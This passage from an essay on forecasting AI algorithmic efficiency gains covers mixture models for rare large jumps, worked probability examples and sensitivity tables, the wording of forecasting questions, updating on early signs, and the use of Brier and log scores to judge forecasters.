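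Commenters on Astral Codex Ten agreed that companies would put their full effort into alternatives only after progress stalled, but pointed out that some researchers are already looking for them. One commenter thought the missing ability was continual learning, in which a system keeps updating what it knows as it works.

Reasoning models provide some support for Alexander's claim, because their large gain on science and mathematics barely changed the trend in overall capability.

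A smooth trend in capability doesn't rule out a huge efficiency gain. Suppose an old method can't score above 70 on some test, and a few months later a new method scores 72 with the same compute. On a graph, this looks like ordinary progress. But the old method couldn't reach 72 with any amount of compute, so the efficiency gain at that score is infinite, while at 60 there may be no gain. A forecasting question therefore needs to measure efficiency at a performance level the old method can reach.

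Alexander also points out that companies now have enough compute to train a promising new method at full scale almost immediately. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. If a new method's advantage grows with compute, full-scale training would reveal most of it at once instead of over several years. The efficiency jump would then be larger than the Transformer's was on arrival, even if capability kept improving fairly smoothly.

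### Putting a weight on the heavy tail

A forecaster can represent this disagreement by combining two models. The first covers the kinds of discoveries already in the record. The second is Byrnes's, in which a single discovery can bring a gain of thousands. Let w be the probability that the second model is right, and q the chance that somebody makes the discovery within the forecast period if it is. The chance of at least one gain of size x or more, for any x up to the size of the new jump, is

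P(x) = 1 − (1 − R(x)) · (1 − w·q)

where R(x) is the chance from ordinary discoveries. As an illustration, suppose ordinary gains of at least 10× arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, and one in a hundred of them is at least 1,000×. A q of 10% over five years is roughly in line with Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years.

| Weight on Byrnes's model | Chance of a 10× gain within five years | Chance of a 1,000× gain within five years |
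|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 41% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 42% | 5.5% |

The weight a forecaster gives to an unprecedented jump hardly affects her estimate of the chance of a tenfold gain, but it largely determines her estimate for a thousandfold one. If she only needs the chance of a tenfold gain, she can better spend her time estimating the ordinary rate of progress.

To choose w, she can estimate three probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier answers are yes:

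1. A learning algorithm thousands of times more efficient than current ones exists, and people could find it.
2. One idea provides most of the gain.
3. Weaker versions are not useful enough to spread the gain over several years.

Multiplying 60%, 30% and 40% gives a weight of about 7%. Someone who finds Byrnes convincing might choose 90%, 80% and 80%, which gives 58%. All six numbers are judgements. A weight of 5–15% seems reasonable, since the brain is real evidence that a very different learning algorithm is possible, but the record gives little reason to expect the brain's whole advantage to arrive at once.

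Cheaper compute could raise q. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later. Many more groups could then run experiments at that scale. The commenter didn't think this alone justified more than about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

The weight on Byrnes's model should rise if a method that doesn't learn from human text matches language models on a broad task with far less compute, and independent researchers confirm the result at several scales. It should also rise if a theory of the cortex leads to a program with practical uses, since Byrnes says existing simulations are only toy models. If either result is three times as likely under Byrnes's model as under the ordinary one, observing it would raise a weight of 7% to about 18%.

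The weight given to such a jump should fall if researchers find useful parts of a brain-like method one at a time and each adds a modest gain to language models. It should also fall if experiments show that people learn no faster than ordinary algorithms when their prior knowledge doesn't help.

Progress in language models is harder to interpret. Byrnes told Liron that he no longer says they will "plateau", because they may keep improving in some ways without ever matching the brain in others. He also said that how capable they have become would have surprised him. He guessed that Anthropic's Claude Code would be worse than him at using a complicated programming language he had invented and never published. If language models passed tests like that one, his claim that they lack something essential would be weaker, but a far more efficient algorithm could still exist.

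A few years without the discovery should hardly change the weight. In this example, Byrnes's model gives only a 10% chance of the discovery within five years, so five years without it would lower a weight of 7% to about 6%. A lack of early signs is also only weak evidence against his model, since he expects the method to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds.

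## Putting the forecast together and scoring it

A forecast of next year's efficiency gain has to combine ordinary progress with the chance of something much larger. A forecaster can build one in this order:

1. Write a question that somebody will be able to answer.
2. Choose a distribution for the yearly gain without any extra jump.
3. Choose a yearly chance of a jump, and a distribution for its size.
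4. Adjust that chance for changes in research effort and experiment compute.
5. Combine the results, then vary each input to see which ones matter.

### Writing the question

Existing questions show how hard the first step is. *Will there be a more sample-efficient pretraining algorithm than next token prediction*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, gets several things right. It specifies the method to beat, which trains a model to guess the next token. A new method can qualify even if it loses in small runs, provided its scaling trend predicts that it would win with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and 15 trillion tokens. Somebody must also use it to train a model as good as GPT-4, and the question allows until July 2027 for that model. At one point the market put the probability at 43%.

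But the question is about learning more from each token, and it allows the new method to need more compute, so a "yes" would not imply a gain in compute efficiency. It sets no numerical threshold for how much better the method has to be, and it requires the machine learning community to accept the method as superior, which nobody can check on a fixed date. It also describes 10²⁶ FLOP as roughly the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, but 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens come to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

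Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a design that differs meaningfully from the Transformer and is significantly better in some important respect. It stood at 27% with months left to run. Traders had to ask whether continual learning or text diffusion would count. Mixture of experts doesn't count, although by some estimates it gave a gain of 7× or more. A new design could count without saving any compute if it avoided some common failing of language models.

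Loose wording also makes changes in a forecast hard to interpret. The community forecast for Metaculus' *Will high-impact research on reducing the sample complexity of Large Language Model* (2023) was 65% from 31 people in late 2024 and later fell to 50% from 33 people. Some forecasters may have seen new evidence, or they may have disagreed about what "high-impact" means.

Convenient proxies also cause problems. A review of AI forecasts from Open Philanthropy notes that the list of the world's fastest supercomputers, used as a benchmark, mostly covers machines that run simulations rather than train AI. It also notes that the number of new papers in a subfield over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the subfield's growth.

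A question about total progress could read: "By what factor will the least training compute needed to match model M on benchmark set B fall between 1 November 2026 and 1 November 2027?" M should be an existing model with published training compute. Training compute should include post-training. Distilled models should either be excluded or have the compute used for the larger model they learned from added to their total. Companies seldom disclose distillation, so the question also needs to name a person or organisation to decide the answer. Epoch AI would be a natural choice because it tracks efficiency gains, but it may not publish the exact figure needed.

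Released models are also a poor guide to the least compute needed to reach their performance. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* notes that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as the Chinchilla balance recommends, because that makes the models cheaper to run.

A controlled test is better for measuring a jump from a single new method. One possible reference is a run by Marin, an open project that trains language models. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team announced an expected loss of 2.252 before a run of 10²³ FLOP, and that the final loss was lower. Forecasters could ask whether anyone will publish a method that reaches that final loss with 10²² FLOP, on the same data and without help from a larger model. Nobody would have to repeat the expensive reference run. The question should include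 a publication deadline and allow perhaps six more months for an independent test.

The question should also state how it resolves if nobody runs the test. If it resolves to "no", a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a discovery and a 60% chance that somebody would publish and test it in time should answer 6%.

Including post-training can change the answer even more. A 2023 study listed in Epoch AI's review estimated gains of 5× to 30× from individual post-training innovations, usually on particular tasks. If the question includes such gains, tenfold jumps may be fairly common, and a base rate from pretraining will be far too low.

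### Combining the trend and the jump

The example below answers the question about total progress. Its inputs are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

Let G be next year's efficiency gain. Its base-10 logarithm is the sum of ordinary progress and any jump:

log₁₀ G = T + J

T has a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.545. This gives a median gain of 10× and an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, matching Anson Ho's personal best guess in his Epoch AI review. In any given year, J equals s, the logarithm of the jump, with probability h, and is 0 otherwise. Here h is 10%, which is also the probability Lindy's rule gives for a successor to the Transformer within a year, and s is 1, for a jump of 10×. The jump is in addition to whatever the trend already includes.

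For a forecast one year ahead, the adjustment for research labour and experiment compute multiplies h by between 1 and 1.5. The example uses 1, so h stays at 10%.

The chance of a gain of at least x is then

P(G ≥ x) = (1 − h)·[1 − Φ((log₁₀ x − μ)/σ)] + h·[1 − Φ((log₁₀ x − μ − s)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean.

A gain of 100× has a base-10 logarithm of 2, which is 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, so ordinary progress alone has a 3.3% chance of reaching it. In a year with a jump, ordinary progress needs to supply only the other 10×, which has a 50% chance. The combined chance is 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 50%, or 8%. For a gain of at least 30×, including the possibility of a jump raises the chance from 19% to 25%.

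A forecaster can also use these numbers to interpret a surprising year. Years with a jump account for 5 percentage points of the 8% chance of a 100× gain, so if she saw such a gain, she should think it 63% likely that a jump had happened. After a 30× gain, she should put that chance at about a third. Neither gain would prove that anyone had discovered a radically better method.

### Changing the inputs

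The table changes one input at a time:

| Inputs | At least 10× | At least 30× | At least 100× | At least 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 50% | 19% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Worked example | 55% | 25% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Trend of 3× a year | 23% | 8% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Jump chance of 2% | 51% | 20% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Jump chance of 25% | 62% | 35% | 15% | 0.8% |
| Heavier tail of jump sizes | 55% | 26% | 9% | 2.2% |
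| Narrower trend (80% interval 4× to 24×) | 55% | 15% | 5% | 0.004% |

In the heavier tail, 70% of jumps are still 10×, but 20% are 100× and 10% are 1,000×.

For a gain of 10×, the trend matters far more than the chance of a jump. Slowing the trend to 3× a year, close to the three estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares, lowers the forecast probability by 32 percentage points. Raising the chance of a jump from 2% to 25% adds only 11 points. At 30×, the two matter about equally. At 100×, the chance of a jump makes the larger difference in percentage points, although the slower trend still cuts the probability to a quarter of its original value. The sizes of jumps hardly matter until the threshold reaches 1,000×, where they matter most.

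The row for 3× keeps the same spread, which implies an 80% interval from 0.6× to 15×. A value below 1× would mean that methods got worse, which is unlikely, so a forecaster who believes in the slower trend should probably narrow the spread as well. Reducing σ to 0.3 lowers the chance of a 100× gain from 2% to 0.4%.

A 25% chance of a jump isn't extreme. If the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction count as two jumps in the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 23% chance of a jump in the next year. But the Chinchilla correction was worth less than 10× in 2023, and counting only the Transformer gives 16%.

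The kind of discovery Byrnes expects adds little to a one-year forecast. With a 7% weight on his model and a 2% yearly chance of the discovery if he is right, it adds about 0.14 percentage points, which matters only for gains of around 1,000× or more. Full automation of AI research could matter more for the largest gains. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives about a 15% chance that it would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. A forecaster who sees a 2% chance of full automation next year would add 0.3 points to the probability of a 100,000× gain, a gain that the worked example treats as practically impossible.

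### Errors in building the model

A trend measured over a decade already includes the jumps that happened in that decade, so it is easy to count them twice. For example, adding a 10% yearly chance of a 10× jump to a trend of 10× a year raises the mean base-10 logarithm of yearly progress from 1 to 1.1, which corresponds to 12.6× a year. A forecaster can detect this error by running her model over past years. Over eleven years, it would predict about 13 times the measured progress.

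If the past trend already includes jumps of the kind she has in mind, she should subtract h·s from the mean, which leaves ordinary progress at 7.9× a year. This lowers the chance of a 100× gain from 8% to 6%, and the chance of a 30× gain from 25% to 21%. The worked example is right only for jumps that would add to the past rate, such as those that extra research labour might bring.

A forecaster can also mistake uncertainty about the slope for randomness from year to year. Most of the spread from 2× to 50× comes from not knowing the true rate. The distinction doesn't affect a one-year forecast, but it matters a lot over five years. If the rate is constant but unknown, the 80% interval for the total five-year gain runs from 32× to about 310 million×. If each year is an independent draw, high and low years partly cancel, and the interval narrows to about 2,700× to 3.6 million×.

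Treating years as independent also makes jumps look too likely. Under that assumption, ordinary progress alone has a 16% chance of producing at least one 100× year in the next five. If the rate is unknown but constant, the chance is 3%, because either every year reaches 100× or none does. Real progress is probably somewhere between these cases. A run of errors in the same direction suggests that the slope was wrong, and the forecaster should change it.

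Mixing results from different scales also distorts a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress may have been only 20× for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Over eleven years, those gains average 1.3× and 2.1× a year. If a forecaster compares the Transformer's 352× gain at the larger scale with the 1.57× yearly trend that Patel and Han measured in small models, the Transformer seems to equal 13 years of progress. At the larger scale's own rate, it equals eight. The forecaster can catch this error by writing the amount of compute beside every trend and jump size.

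### Updating on early signs

A steeper scaling line in a published test is the earliest useful sign of a breakthrough, but only if the old and new methods ran on the same data. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for a Transformer, while DeepMind's Chinchilla team got 0.154 with different data and tokenization. A new method with an exponent of 0.12 would look better than a Transformer if compared with the first figure and worse if compared with the second.

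Small tests also produce many false positives. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

*Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, from the AI company Nous Research, is a good example to weigh. For the first 20–40% of training, the model reads and predicts groups of neighbouring tokens, averaging their representations, and then it trains normally. Nous reports that its own method reaches the same loss two to three times as fast, with the same number of operations per step. Its largest test used a model with 10 billion parameters, about a billion of them active for each token. The model read 2 trillion tokens with the new method and 1.05 trillion with ordinary training, so the ordinary run took roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

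That test is much larger than many new methods get, but the developer ran it. If the result holds, a 2.5× saving equals about five months of progress at 10× a year, or ten months at 3× a year. Improvements of that size are part of the trend, so the forecaster shouldn't add a jump for this one. If the gain kept growing from the smallest model to the largest and other teams found the same pattern, that would be a sign of a jump.

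Independent replication removes many errors in tuning and measurement, and adoption by several companies suggests that the method works at the scale they care about. But adoption is weak evidence of how large the efficiency gain is. In October 2024 Jack Gallagher bet that within a year "we mostly don't use Adam anymore". Adam is the standard optimizer, the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, rates this partially correct, because developers had used an alternative called Muon for the language models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. A new optimizer can spread quickly and still improve efficiency by much less than 10×.

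To update, the forecaster multiplies the odds of a jump by how much more often she would expect to see the sign if a jump were coming than if it weren't. The ratios in this table are invented:

| Sign | Ratio | Chance of a jump | Chance of a 100× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10% | 8% |
| Steeper scaling line in a published test | 2 | 18% | 12% |
| Independent replication at several scales | 2 | 31% | 18% |
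| Adoption by several companies | 3 | 57% | 30% |

Each ratio must account for the earlier signs, since companies are more likely to adopt a method that others have replicated. Three news stories about the same experiment count as one sign.

The sign also has to be relevant to the question. In Manifold's market on architectures, one trader bought "yes" after Nvidia replaced 92% of the attention layers in a model with a different design. The model matched Transformers on several benchmarks and ran three times as fast. This result is relevant to whether a new architecture will spread, but a model's running speed shows very little about how much compute its training took.

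Companies that keep their methods secret delay all three signs. Outsiders may first see a model that is better than its estimated compute would suggest, and they can't tell whether the cause was a new method, better data or a wrong estimate. A year without signs is therefore weaker evidence against a jump than it seems. If outsiders would see signs of 80% of jumps within a year, a year without signs lowers the chance that one has happened from 10% to 2%. If secrecy reduces that 80% to 30%, the chance falls only to 7%. The forecast also depends on whether the question asks about discovery or publication, because a company might publish a method two years after discovering it.

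### Scoring a forecast

Gallagher's bet is hard to score because it has no stated probability and people could disagree about what "mostly" means. For a yes-or-no question with a stated probability, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better.

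One resolved case is the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of an AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came true in 2025. The table compares that forecast with three invented ones:

| Probability given | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | −1.39 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | −3.77 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | −6.91 |

Forecasts of 2.3% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, but 0.1% gets a much worse log score. A forecast of zero would have had a log score of minus infinity. This favours the log score for rare jumps, where the difference between one in fifty and one in a thousand matters a great deal. If AI had not reached gold level, 2.3% would have had a slightly better log score than 10%, −0.02 compared with −0.11.

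The log and Brier scores can even rank forecasters differently when a question has more than two outcomes, such as no jump, a jump of 10× to 100×, and a larger one. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of a football match that ends in a win. One person had given 55% to a win, 45% to a draw and nothing to a loss, and another had given 50%, 30% and 20%. The first person gets the better log score because they gave the win a higher probability. The second gets the better Brier score because that score also depends on how each person divided the remaining probability.

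Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that a betting-style score used to rank earthquake forecasts is in general improper and can favour a model other than the true one.

Prizes can remove the incentive a proper scoring rule gives forecasters to report their true probabilities. If only the winner gets paid, someone in second place has a reason to exaggerate and hope for luck. MacKay was leading his department's football tournament with a few games to go, and submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated to protect his lead. A tournament on efficiency jumps should therefore pay in proportion to the score, or collect all forecasts before any question resolves.

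Scoring only the years in which a jump happened would also be a mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes encourages people to overpredict them. Suppose jumps happen in 10% of years. In jump years, a forecaster who always says 90% gets a log score of −0.11, which beats the −2.30 of one who honestly says 10%. Over all years, the honest forecaster averages −0.33 and the other −2.08.

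### Telling skill from luck

Suppose the true chance of a jump is 10% a year, one forecaster always says 10%, and a rival always says 2%. On the log score, the rival gains 0.085 on the first forecaster in every year without a jump and loses 1.61 in every year with one. After ten years, the first forecaster leads only if at least one jump has occurred, which has a 65% chance, so there is a 35% chance that the rival has the better record despite the worse forecast.

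Serafini and colleagues give formulas for the mean and variance of the difference between two scores, from which the necessary length of the record follows. If the better forecaster's average yearly lead is d and its standard deviation is v, she will be ahead with a probability of about 95% after

N = (1.645·v/d)²

years. Against the rival who says 2%, d is 0.084 and v is 0.508, so N is about 98.

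| Rival's yearly forecast | Years needed, log score | Years needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 152 |
| 25% | 56 | 43 |

These are approximations, since jumps are too rare for the normal distribution to fit closely, but a few years of yes-or-no forecasts clearly can't show which forecasts are better. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference in scores and expressing no preference when it includes zero.

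Asking more questions helps if their outcomes are independent. Ten such questions a year, each with the same 10% chance, would reduce the 98 years to about ten. Ten questions about the same possible discovery would hardly help, because they would all resolve together.

A forecaster who always says 10% when jumps happen in 10% of years is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.09. To do better, she has to give higher probabilities before jumps than before quiet years, which requires early signs that distinguish the two.

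Numerical forecasts of the yearly gain can show who forecasts better much sooner than forecasts of rare jumps, which could take longer than the forecasters' lifetimes. Suppose one person's median is 10× a year and another's is 3×, both with the spread used in the worked example. If the true gains average 10× and vary by that spread from year to year, about twelve years of results would show with 95% probability that the first person was better. If most of the spread is uncertainty about the slope, and measured gains vary by only 0.2 in base-10 logarithms, two years would be enough.
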